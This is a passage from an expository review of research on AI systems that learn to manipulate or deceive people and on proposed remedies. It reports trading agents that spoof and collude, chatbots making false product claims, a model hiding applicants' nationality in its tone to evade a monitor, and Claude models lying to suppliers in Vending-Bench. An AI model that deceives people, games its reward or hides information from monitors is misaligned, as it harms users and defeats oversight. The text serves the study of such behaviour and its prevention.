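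Byrd concludes that the remedies let the program make money without learning to spoof. The ratings support this, but with either remedy the book readers still lost about 60 times as much as they did with the honest rule. So the program may have learned another way to mislead them that the detector didn't recognize, much as the chatbot in the booking task switched to a tactic its judge missed. Byrd warns that the method can stop only behavior the detector recognizes.

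### Language models in the market

A trading program with a language model can send false signals in words, as well as through orders as in spoofing. In a *pump and dump*, someone talks up a share they own and then sells it. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) connected a trading program to a small Llama model that wrote social media posts. About every 30 seconds, the program chose how many shares to trade and how positive the next post should be. Another simulated trader bought or sold based on how positive or negative the posts were.

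The program's reward was the change in the value of its holdings, and it learned to raise its profit by manipulating the mood of its posts. One post said that Apple was about to have a "MAJOR MOONSHOT". Byrd had given the program control over the mood and included a trader that treated the posts as true. He kept the posts on an offline feed to avoid accidentally committing securities fraud.

Language models given ordinary trading tasks have behaved better. In such tasks, *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) recorded conduct alerts only for models trading with themselves, and none for spoofing patterns.

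### Trading less to earn more

Traders who know more than the rest of the market can also profit by keeping their orders small. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this in a version of Albert Kyle's 1985 market model. A few informed traders know what a share is worth, while *noise traders* buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. A market maker sees only the total of everyone's orders and sets the price accordingly, so an informed trader who buys a lot pushes the price up and reveals what they know.

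Suppose two informed traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and that every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. In the Nash equilibrium, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by $8, and each makes $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18,000. But if one of them then buys 4,500, that trader makes $20,250 and the other makes $13,500. Each is therefore tempted to buy more, just as each player in the pricing game is tempted to undercut. When both hold back, the price also ends up $6 below the share's value instead of $4, so anyone selling gets a worse deal.

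Dou and colleagues used Q-learning programs as the informed traders. The programs could not communicate and remembered only the previous period's price and share value. In a wide range of markets, they earned more than the competitive profit in one of two ways.

In markets with little noise trading and prices that reflected information poorly, the programs learned to punish unusually large orders. They couldn't see each other's orders, but a large one moved the price. When the price moved far from the level that mutual restraint would produce, they all traded aggressively, which reduced everyone's profit. Heavy noise trading prevents this because a price jump could as easily come from random buyers as from a rival. Dou and colleagues prove that the threat of punishment can't sustain collusion when there is a lot of noise trading or when prices reflect information very well.

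The programs earned too much in those markets anyway, because of a bias in how they learned. To continue the example, suppose noise traders randomly push the price up or down by $4 while the rival buys 3,000 shares:

| Program's order | Profit if noise raises the price | Profit if noise lowers the price | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 shares | $6,000 | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 shares | $2,250 | $38,250 | $20,250 |

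The larger order is better on average, but its results vary more. A program that gives a lot of weight to recent results may stop placing large orders after some bad luck, and it then gets no new results to correct its low estimate. If good luck makes the estimate too high, the program keeps placing the order and later results correct it. The programs therefore tend to drop aggressive orders, and each profits from the others doing the same. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

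Less noise trading makes collusion by punishment work better but weakens collusion that comes from the learning bias. Giving future profits more weight also strengthens collusion by punishment but has little effect on the other kind.

All the programs used the same algorithm with the same settings, which makes both kinds more likely. Real firms might do the same if they build on similar models. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that naive traders can produce efficient market results if their errors are independent, but traders that run on the same model may share their errors. Dou and colleagues also argue that no firm would switch to a better algorithm, because its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would disappear. This argument is less convincing, since the firm could make a lot of money before its rivals caught up.

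Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion requires an agreement or intent. He has a point about the word "collusion", especially for the learning bias, which involves no threats. But other investors still trade at worse prices, whatever the behavior is called.

Markets of language models are similarly hard to interpret. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested three groups of models in a type of auction where human traders reliably reach an efficient result, and the models did not. Prices above the competitive level may therefore come from poor trading. This is consistent with the forced-deviation audit in which GPT-5.5 did not punish its rivals.

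### Spoofing law and programs without stated intent

The United States banned spoofing in 2010. The law defines it as placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before it trades. The definition refers to intent because canceling orders is normal. In the Nasdaq data, when Apple's order book was balanced, traders placed about seven limit orders to buy per second and canceled about six.

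In 2020, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases, including a record $920 million settlement. Prosecutors can look for a human spoofer's intent in messages or in the design of a program. But if a program learns to spoof on its own, its owner may have told it only to make a profit, and nothing in the program shows why it placed an order. Under CFTC guidance, reckless trading does not count as spoofing. Byrd infers that accidental spoofing by a program may be legal, and Mizuta cites a law review article that reached a similar conclusion about market manipulation in general.

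An investigator could still test a program for intent, in the sense of whether it would act differently if the outcome were guaranteed. The investigator could rerun a simulated market with the sale already certain and check whether the program still placed the large buy order. If it didn't, the purpose of the order was to bring about the sale. Even this might not satisfy the US definition, which requires intent to cancel the order. Cartea and colleagues found situations in which their program does better if somebody fills its large order, so it has no intent to cancel in any useful sense, yet the order misleads other traders just as much. A rule about false signals would cover that case better than one about cancellation. The problem is smaller in the United Kingdom, where market manipulation does not require intent.

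Regulators have so far imposed duties on firms and developers instead of defining what intent means for a program. European Union standards require firms to test that their trading algorithms don't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, that requires developers of trading algorithms to register as securities traders and follow the same rules of conduct as other traders.

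Backtesting alone would miss manipulation, as it did in Mizuta's comparison run, so a firm also needs a simulated market with traders who respond to orders. Byrd recommends such simulations and suggests that regulators encourage or require firms to use a set of detectors during training.

None of these studies reports a real trading program that taught itself to spoof. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, notes that most evidence on market conduct comes from simulations and that few studies have observed agents trading together in a live market. Outside researchers would struggle to find a case, because public data don't show which orders came from the same trader. Exchanges and regulators can get account records, and researchers with such records from the Korea Exchange found widespread spoofing. But the records show only what an account did, so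 an investigator would also need the program's training history to tell whether a person had chosen the strategy.

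## Objectives that give no credit for influencing people

Byrd's remedies for spoofing penalize behavior that a detector recognizes, so a program can still profit by misleading traders in ways the detector misses. Other researchers have proposed changing how the reward is calculated, so that a system gains nothing by influencing people even if nobody notices the influence. The system can still use its human model to predict what people want.

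### Advice scored as if the client had accepted it

Drexler applies this idea to systems that give advice. An adviser optimized for results has reason to manipulate its clients, for example by understating the risks. Drexler would instead optimize advice for the results it would have if the client accepted it. How well a plan works once someone follows it doesn't depend on how likely they were to follow it, so the adviser gains nothing by pressing the client to accept.

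Suppose an adviser can offer one of two plans, and a rejected plan is worth nothing:

| Plan | Value if followed | Chance of acceptance | Score by results | Score given acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 10 |
| B, with flattery | 8 | 90% | 7.2 | 8 |

Plan B scores higher when plans are scored by results, and plan A scores higher when they are scored by results given acceptance. Adding flattery to plan A could raise its score for results from 5 to 9, but its score for results given acceptance would stay at 10.

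The drawback is that the adviser also gets no credit for offering something people will use. A plan worth 11 that nobody would ever follow beats plan A. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* shows why a developer might want to count acceptance. One of the assistants in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) scores a proposed change as

P·V(new) + (1 − P)·V(current)

where P is the predicted chance that the user accepts, and V is the value of each situation. The simulated users are less likely to accept changes that are far from what they already have, so the assistant has reason to propose smaller ones. That seems harmless while acceptance depends only on the proposal. If the assistant could also choose its wording, the same formula would reward flattery.

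Drexler's argument holds if someone can impose acceptance from outside, for example in a simulation or a trial that assigns plans at random. But an adviser usually learns from clients who chose to accept, and its wording can affect which clients do. Suppose half the clients are experienced investors and half are beginners. Plan A is worth 12 to the experienced clients and 8 to the beginners, an average of 10. Plan B is worth 14 and 2, an average of 8. If the adviser describes plan B in a way that puts beginners off, the average among those who accept is 14, so B scores higher than A. The beginners get nothing, although plan A would have given them 8. The adviser has again gained by influencing clients' choices, this time by discouraging some of them from accepting.

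*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a related problem in scoring experts. Ordinary scoring rules fail when a client always follows the expert's advice and sees only the result of that choice, because the client can't check what the other options would have led to. Advice to carry an umbrella doesn't have this problem, since the person can check whether it rained even if they left the umbrella at home. When the problem does arise, a strict guarantee of honesty generally requires the client to choose partly at random, with some chance of picking each option, which few patients or investors would agree to.

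An adviser may also benefit from the decision itself. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows that such an adviser has reason to misreport its beliefs unless the payment rule corrects for this. A shopping assistant that earns a commission has the same incentive, so scoring its advice by how well it turns out if accepted won't help if the commission still counts toward its reward.

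Drexler warns that competition may favor manipulative systems. If developers succeed by attracting users, the systems that give the most appealing advice will succeed, even when that advice is harmful.

### Feedback after the outcome

An experiment with shopping chatbots supports this warning. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) trained two versions of a small Llama model to help people choose between three products. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation had shown whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. A language model played the shoppers and supplied the ratings. The version trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution.

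The researchers then tested both versions with 200 people. They scored a purchase at −1 if it didn't meet the shopper's requirement and at up to 1 if it did, depending on the price. Buying nothing scored 0.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
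| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. A company that compared the two by immediate ratings would have no reason to choose the more honest one.

The method requires the simulated outcome to be independent of what the chatbot told the shopper. This removes the reward for raising false hopes, but the chatbot can still earn reward by steering people toward purchases that will please them. A more capable system might also change what pleases them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to judging a system by people's final preferences, since the system may have produced those preferences.

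### Holding preferences to a baseline

Another approach is to calculate the reward as if the system had not changed anyone's preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a diagram of how actions lead to rewards. For a recommender, it has two paths:

- recommendation → clicks
- recommendation → user's preferences → later clicks

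A *path-specific objective* counts only the first path. The designers mark the user's preferences as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what they should be and easy to do harm by steering them. The system then maximizes

U(a, Z_ā)

where U is the total reward, a is the recommendation it is considering, ā is a default recommendation, and Z_ā stands for the preferences the user would have had after the default.

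In the earlier ten-session example, a user acquired a taste for provocative items after three sessions. If the default is to show neutral items, the objective counts clicks as if the user never acquired that taste. Provocative items then get 0.4 clicks per session, or 4.0 in total, while neutral items get 5.0. The extra clicks from user tampering no longer count, so the system shows neutral items.

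The system can still respond to changes it didn't plan. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path for a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long path for a reward of 1. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path, and its objective gives it no reason to help them out of the river.

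The choice of default matters. Suppose a company sets the default once, before the first session, by predicting what its existing provocative recommender would do to the user. The calculation then assumes that the user will have acquired the taste by session four. If neutral items always earn 0.5 clicks, the best plan is to show neutral items for three sessions and provocative ones for the other seven. The user then actually acquires the taste, after session six. The new system gets no credit for causing the shift, but it causes it anyway because the default assumes the shift will happen regardless.

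Even with a sensible baseline, a system with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in the toy news recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, where users always grow more interested in what they see. The objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. It didn't stop the drift, some of which occurred even with random recommendations. The method makes a system safe only if influence that nobody is aiming for is mostly harmless, a condition the researchers call *stability*. Twitter's ranking is an example of how this condition can fail, because it can promote angry posts without any incentive to change anyone.

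Designers must also decide what counts as delicate. In the news recommender, the researchers treated users' interests as delicate but let the system earn credit for their loyalty, since good service makes people come back. A company that made the same choice would still reward its recommender for making the app habit-forming.

The method could also apply to trading, because Farquhar and colleagues list an asset's market price as something designers might want to protect. In the earlier spoofing example, a fake order raised other traders' estimates of a share's value. If the program calculated its reward as if those estimates had not moved, the fake order would earn it nothing, because in that calculation nobody would pay its asking price. But the developer would need to know how the traders would have behaved without the order. When the trading takes several steps, experiments alone can't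 reveal this, so the developer must rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* compares path-specific objectives with *shielding*, which monitors an agent and replaces an unsafe policy with a safe one. Shielding doesn't require changing the reward, but, like Byrd's detector, it can stop only what the monitor recognizes.

### Penalizing preference shifts

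A designer can also keep the usual reward and subtract a penalty when users' preferences move too far. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) first trains a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's preferences and predicts how a new recommender would change them, so a company could check for unwanted shifts before releasing the recommender.

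They then train the recommender to maximize the sum of three scores for each item a user picks. The scores measure how much the item appeals to the user's current preferences, to their original preferences, and to the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. A recommender that makes someone love items they would otherwise have disliked does well on the first score but badly on the other two.

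In a simulation where the researchers trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users, the average totals were:

| Items judged by | Long horizon, no penalty | One step, no penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |
| All three | 6.33 | 9.69 | 16.05 |

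The large gain in the bottom row is expected, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum. The top row is more informative because it shows the loss of engagement, which is about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising would surely notice it. Because the researchers designed the simulated users so that a long-horizon recommender could gain by changing them, the results don't show how large the problem or the loss of engagement would be with real people.

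Errors in the human model can hide some of the harm. When the researchers trained the unpenalized recommender on their learned model, the recommender's estimated combined score was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. The estimate was still lower than the penalized recommender's, so the model was good enough to choose between the two.

Neither baseline is neutral, because a random feed also influences people and their original preferences go out of date. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives an example in which maximizing original preferences causes a worse problem. Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that maximizes his original preferences pushes him to become a poet and stay one, no matter how unhappy he is.

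That paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious objectives allows a system to influence someone only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences they could come to have. In some of the paper's examples, the only policy this objective allows is to do nothing.

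### Rewarding one step at a time

One-step, or *myopic*, training removes the incentive to influence people for later reward. It needs no baseline and no record of anyone's preferences, but it can't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. It may even encourage such influence, because it also ignores later harms. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes users trust the recommender less later, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

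Myopic training also makes it harder for a system to learn useful plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to recover some of that ability with an overseer who judges whether each action is likely to help later. The agent maximizes

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The overseer may look ahead but must not wait to see what happens. The agent therefore learns only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

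In one test, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used that tone to decide. With MONA, the model's accuracy was close to the best possible without knowing the nationality.

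The protection disappeared when the approval came from simulating what a fixed copy of the decision-maker would do with each summary, and the model again learned to hide the nationality in its tone. MONA therefore conflicts with Liang and colleagues' method, which shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate. Seeing outcomes helps evaluators catch a false claim in a single conversation, but it can also lead them to reward a plan they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think foresight, combined with other checks on single actions, will be safer for systems much more capable than people.

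MONA can't fix sycophancy, because flattery can earn a good rating in a single step. The harmful chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained needed only one or two exchanges to earn theirs. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about an action's consequences. An overseer can also approve of deception. When the negotiating agent in *Deal or No Deal?* asked for books that were worthless to it, the benefit came later in the conversation. Myopic training would give no credit for that later benefit, but an overseer who cared only about the final score might recognize a good bluff and reward it.

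How much this training reduces performance depends on the overseer. An agent trained this way probably won't discover a move like AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a blunder to top Go players until after the game. In 2025 the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

A test in which a myopic system does not influence people is only weak evidence that the training worked. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it has too little capacity or training, or by chance.

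### Tasks where influence is the job

Some tasks can't be done without influencing people. If the designers of a mathematics tutor treat everything a student believes as delicate, the tutor gets no credit for teaching. The designers could instead treat only some beliefs as delicate, such as how much the student thinks they need the tutor, and reward gains in mathematical skill. That seems workable for mathematics because a test can measure the skill. It is harder for a therapist because a change in what the client wants may be recovery or a new dependence.

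Negotiation is a particular problem for Drexler's rule because negotiating is mostly a matter of getting the other side to accept. In *Deal or No Deal?*, one agent valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at nothing. If accepted, a demand for every item is worth 10 points, and so is a request for just the hats. The rule therefore gives a reasonable offer the same score as one that nobody would accept. A developer would have to include the chance of acceptance in the score and limit how the agent may raise it, for example by allowing better offers and true statements but not false statements.

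### Training models not to deceive

Some recent work trains language models directly to be honest and leaves the task's incentives in place. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that the original model deceived 51% of the time when it had an incentive to. Fine-tuning it on honest behavior, together with a reward for outcomes, lowered the rate to 40%. Training on preferences for honest replies had no statistically clear effect. The models that still lied did so in much the same ways as before, mainly by inventing policies, coercing people and leaving things out.

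*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports a much larger improvement. Its method, PACT, cut deception from over 50% to under 3% on cases left out of training, in two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. The paper also explains the problem with a simpler method, which records what a model says when it has no reason to lie, then trains it to say the same under pressure. This reduces deception, but the model also learns to ignore its context, including legitimate instructions and requests to keep a secret, because the honest answer used as a baseline leaves that context out. PACT avoided this side effect.

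These two results don't show how much better unlearning works than fine-tuning, because they come from different models and tests. Neither method changes what the task rewards, so a company that later trained an honest model on users' ratings or sales could teach it to deceive again.

### Rules on conduct

Lawmakers and AI companies have also written rules against manipulation itself. The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative and deceptive techniques since February 2025. The ban applies only if a technique materially distorts people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be either the technique's objective or its effect, so a regulator doesn't always have to prove that distortion was the objective. But the harm requirement excludes a lot. For example, a chatbot that flatters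 someone into buying a slightly worse kettle probably doesn't break the rule.

The companies' rules have no such threshold. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It says Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, so covertness is a sign of manipulation but not part of its definition.

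OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The October 2025 version said OpenAI would not allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including human agency, and honesty and transparency. The revision relies more on the model's judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. That may help the model handle the many forms manipulation can take, but it also makes violations harder for outsiders to identify.

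Akbulut and colleagues separately measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how far it changes people's beliefs and behavior. They ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and some of the decisions had real stakes. Checking compliance with a company's rule against manipulating people requires the first measure, while checking compliance with the AI Act also requires the second, along with evidence of harm.

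The company documents cover only those companies' own models, so they don't apply to most recommenders, pricing programs or open-weight chatbots. Even the models they cover are also influenced by whatever score a customer gives them, which can conflict with the documents. Several Claude models released after the January 2026 constitution lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench, which scored only money, although at least one had reasoned that the customers were part of a simulation.

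## Building AI that does not model people

A better objective can remove a system's reason to manipulate people, but not its ability to do so. If the developers get the objective wrong, a system that understands people well can use that understanding against them. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) propose a more radical precaution, building advanced AI with no human model at all. Ramana Kumar worked at DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They wanted more research on this approach alongside the usual ones, and didn't consider their arguments decisive.

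Drexler thinks broad knowledge is safe as long as the goal is bounded, but Kumar and Garrabrant worry about the knowledge itself, even when developers intend a bounded task.

### When a good-looking plan is weak evidence

Suppose a city wants an AI system to design its transit network. The developers first run the system on invented cities. Its designs look sensible, and it supports them with arguments and statistics. Kumar and Garrabrant say that how far the developers should trust these designs depends on whether the system has a human model. A human model mostly captures what people approve of after a limited look, which differs from what they want on reflection.

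Suppose half of all the designs a system might produce are good, and reviewers like 90% of the good ones. If the system knows only about transit, perhaps 20% of the bad designs also look good. The chance that a good-looking design really is good is then

0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

If the system also uses knowledge of what impresses reviewers, perhaps 80% of its bad designs look good. The chance that a design that looks good is actually good then falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, so the city learns almost nothing from the review. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exams instead of the subject, which makes a high score weaker evidence of what the student knows.

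They describe the problem as a loss of *independent audits*, because the system's output and the reviewers' judgment now draw on the same information. Leaving out the human model only partly solves this, because developers who reject a bad design will fix the system and try again, which also selects for designs that fool them. If five versions each produce a bad design with a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 67%. But developers can repeat this only so often, while a system that optimizes for approval may test designs against its human model millions of times.

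The argument is strongest when training rewards the system for using its knowledge of reviewers, as training on approval does. This kind of training taught the chatbots to claim success when a booking had failed.

### From predicting people to manipulating them

Bugs may make a finished system slightly different from the one its developers intended. Kumar and Garrabrant want every system close to the intended one to be safe too, and they object to human modelling because it "is very close to human manipulation in design space." A model that predicts how people will respond can also predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook.

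A small change to Cicero's value filter, with no new knowledge of people, would have made Cicero always send the most influential message.

One commenter on the essay doubted that an AI that models people is close to manipulating them. The commenter's example was a police department that trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes its detectives will solve. Nobody would worry that this model was close to committing the perfect crime. That seems right, but the police model only outputs a probability, whereas Cicero used its predictions to choose what to say. A model of people is close to manipulation when it is connected to something that picks actions.

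Bugs could also corrupt a system's goal. An error that reversed the goal of a puzzle-solving system would leave the puzzles unsolved, but the same error in a system built to satisfy human preferences could make it work against everything people want. Even a system with the right values could be a target for extortion, because others would know what to threaten.

Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative risks. A very detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, a possibility Bostrom calls *mind crime*. And because people plan and pursue goals, a system built to predict them might develop parts that do the same. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modeling makes this second problem only slightly more likely.

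### The behaviorist genie and STEM AI

*Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, describes a design by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. A *genie* here is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. A *behaviorist* genie may model minds only in ways its designers have approved, but it can understand physical objects and technology as deeply as its designers like. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied behavior and avoided discussing inner mental states.

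The restriction on modeling people is hard to enforce. The genie would have to detect whenever it was modeling a person or something people had affected, such as a road or a market. Alternatively, human monitors could approve each new subject before the genie thought about it, but they would have 86,400 subjects to check each day if it raised one every second.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, says in a comment on the Arbital entry that he would be shocked if developers gave up so much capability for safety. He also doubts that the restriction would help much. He argues that if a system is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way.

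*STEM AI* restricts the training data instead. As Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, describes it, developers train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it isn't modeling anything else. Such a system might still be very valuable, for example in working out how proteins fold. But it couldn't help with research on aligning AI with human values, because its safety is supposed to come from not modeling people. It might also produce technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build, and it could still design another system that does model people.

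### What tasks and overseers reveal

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves list several difficulties with this approach. Transit networks serve people, so even describing the task of designing one reveals something about them. Puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them. It is also hard to state exactly what we want from a system without relying on it to understand us, since written objectives usually leave out things we care about. For some jobs, imitating human thinking may work best. And if someone did build a very good theorem prover without modeling people, it isn't obvious how they would use it to make the future go well.

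*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a transcript of Garrabrant's February 2021 debate with Rohin Shah about the proposal. By then, Garrabrant's main reason for supporting the proposal had changed. He thought that with 20 years of work, researchers might learn to tell from a system's internal workings whether it was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether it meant to help those people or manipulate them. He therefore thought it would be easier to prohibit all thinking about people than only the harmful kind.

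Shah replied that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. A physics system could learn from human feedback and still model people very little, while a sales system would have to model them in detail. Garrabrant answered that safety methods often have people judge how a system reaches its answers as well as the answers, and that those judgments reveal how people think. Shah accepted this and said he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim. He guessed, using numbers he admitted making up, that such feedback might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a sales system only 1% more.

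Keeping an AI system from modeling people can conflict with another safety goal, keeping its methods understandable. A system trained with MONA, which uses an overseer's feedback, has an incentive to learn what the overseer likes. A system trained without that feedback learns less about people but may reach its answers in ways nobody understands.

Shah also thought that ignorance of people would stop working as a safeguard once systems became far more intelligent than we are. A system pursuing more resources would benefit from studying the people who controlled those resources, and it could learn quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever. Both thought it unlikely to succeed, but Shah considered the main alternative, training with close human oversight, over a hundred times more likely to work. Garrabrant wanted to explore both approaches because their risks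 differ and neither satisfied him.

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano worries that a system asked to answer questions honestly may instead learn to predict what a person would say. Hiding information about people would make that harder, but he expects the system could still learn some of it from anything people have made. He also distrusts safety that depends on keeping fixed facts from an increasingly capable system, and prefers methods that work even if the system understands people well.

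### Filtering people out of a language model

The leading AI systems of 2026 are first trained on human text, which contains far more about people than Kumar and Garrabrant want AI to learn. The practical question is whether developers can remove that knowledge.

The most encouraging evidence comes from an attempt to keep language models from learning medicine, which served as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used a small classifier to mark medical words and phrases in the training text, then either hid these from the model or let it read them without learning to predict them.

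Hiding them worked best. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Their results in other subjects hardly changed, apart from a slight loss in biology.

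Filtering was also harder to undo than *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. An attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to restore the largest model's medical ability when the researchers had hidden the medical words as when they had used a leading unlearning method.

Knowledge of people would be much harder to filter than knowledge of biological hazards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), one filter for biological hazards removed about 5% of the documents from the final stage of training. A filter for beliefs, desires and motives would have to remove parts of nearly every novel, news story and email. A model can also learn from the little that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

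They also found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it has never studied. After training in refusal, models that had never seen the medical words refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary requests no more often. The researchers think the models were mostly separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Earlier work found that models trained on less toxic text become worse at recognizing toxicity, perhaps because toxic text uses ordinary words. Writing about what people think and want also uses ordinary words, so it probably resembles toxicity more than medicine. Refusal training may therefore be less useful for a behaviorist genie, which must recognize when a problem involves people.

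A filtered model can also learn from text it receives later. Rathi and Radford note that filtering whole documents doesn't protect against someone supplying the missing information in a prompt. An assistant that talks with people all day would keep receiving information about them.

Removing the knowledge after training also has problems. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters behind *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe. In a typical test, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the model has to say what someone who has read only the label thinks is inside. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters made it much worse at such tests.

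The researchers tried not to change the parameters that matter most for language, but most of the models also got worse at a general knowledge test and at copying long passages. The changed parameters help a model track where words are in a text, so the experiment may have damaged the models' ability to read rather than removed any specific knowledge of minds. The researchers found no comparable set of parameters in models that track word positions differently.

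Two papers point to further obstacles. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models' theory of mind is functionally integrated with their ability to understand what speakers mean in context. A model without theory of mind might therefore misunderstand its instructions. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that dangerous knowledge and toxic language need different unlearning methods because models represent them differently. A method that removes dangerous knowledge, such as facts about viruses, may therefore fail to remove social skills.

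Even successfully removing an AI's ability to model people might not prevent it from influencing them. According to *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), language models can persuade people without planning around what those people think. This fits the experiments in which personalizing a chatbot's arguments made them little more persuasive, and the Overcooked agents that got people to step aside without any useful model of them.

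### Proof systems and separate components

Google DeepMind's geometry system, AlphaGeometry, is a partial example of AI that does not model people. Its language model suggests additions to a diagram, such as a new point, and a separate program works out what follows by fixed rules. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) explains that the language model learned from about 100 million computer-generated proofs. It therefore needed no text written by people. The fixed rules also provide the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant want, because an argument can't pass just by sounding convincing.

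Building AI this way narrows the range of problems it can handle. AlphaGeometry's formal language suits its geometry problems but can't express many of the statements that advanced mathematics needs. Its developers did not rely only on artificial data for its successor. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes training on about 300 million generated theorems, but one of the approaches it covers starts from Gemini models that had already learned mathematics in ordinary language.

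A developer could apply the same division more widely by having a language model turn a request into a formal problem, then giving that problem to a solver that has no information about people. Reviewers could then trust the solution more, but they would still have to check that the language model had stated the right problem. For a transit network, stating the problem includes deciding how much a shorter journey is worth compared with a cheaper ticket, and a language model that can predict what impresses people could still mislead reviewers about that choice.

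### Choosing which tasks to automate

None of this can make a negotiator or a recommender safe, because neither can do its job without predicting people. One reader of the Bensinger transcript suggested limiting a system to the social understanding of a five-year-old, but a negotiator with that limit would negotiate poorly, so its owner would have a strong reason to remove the limit.

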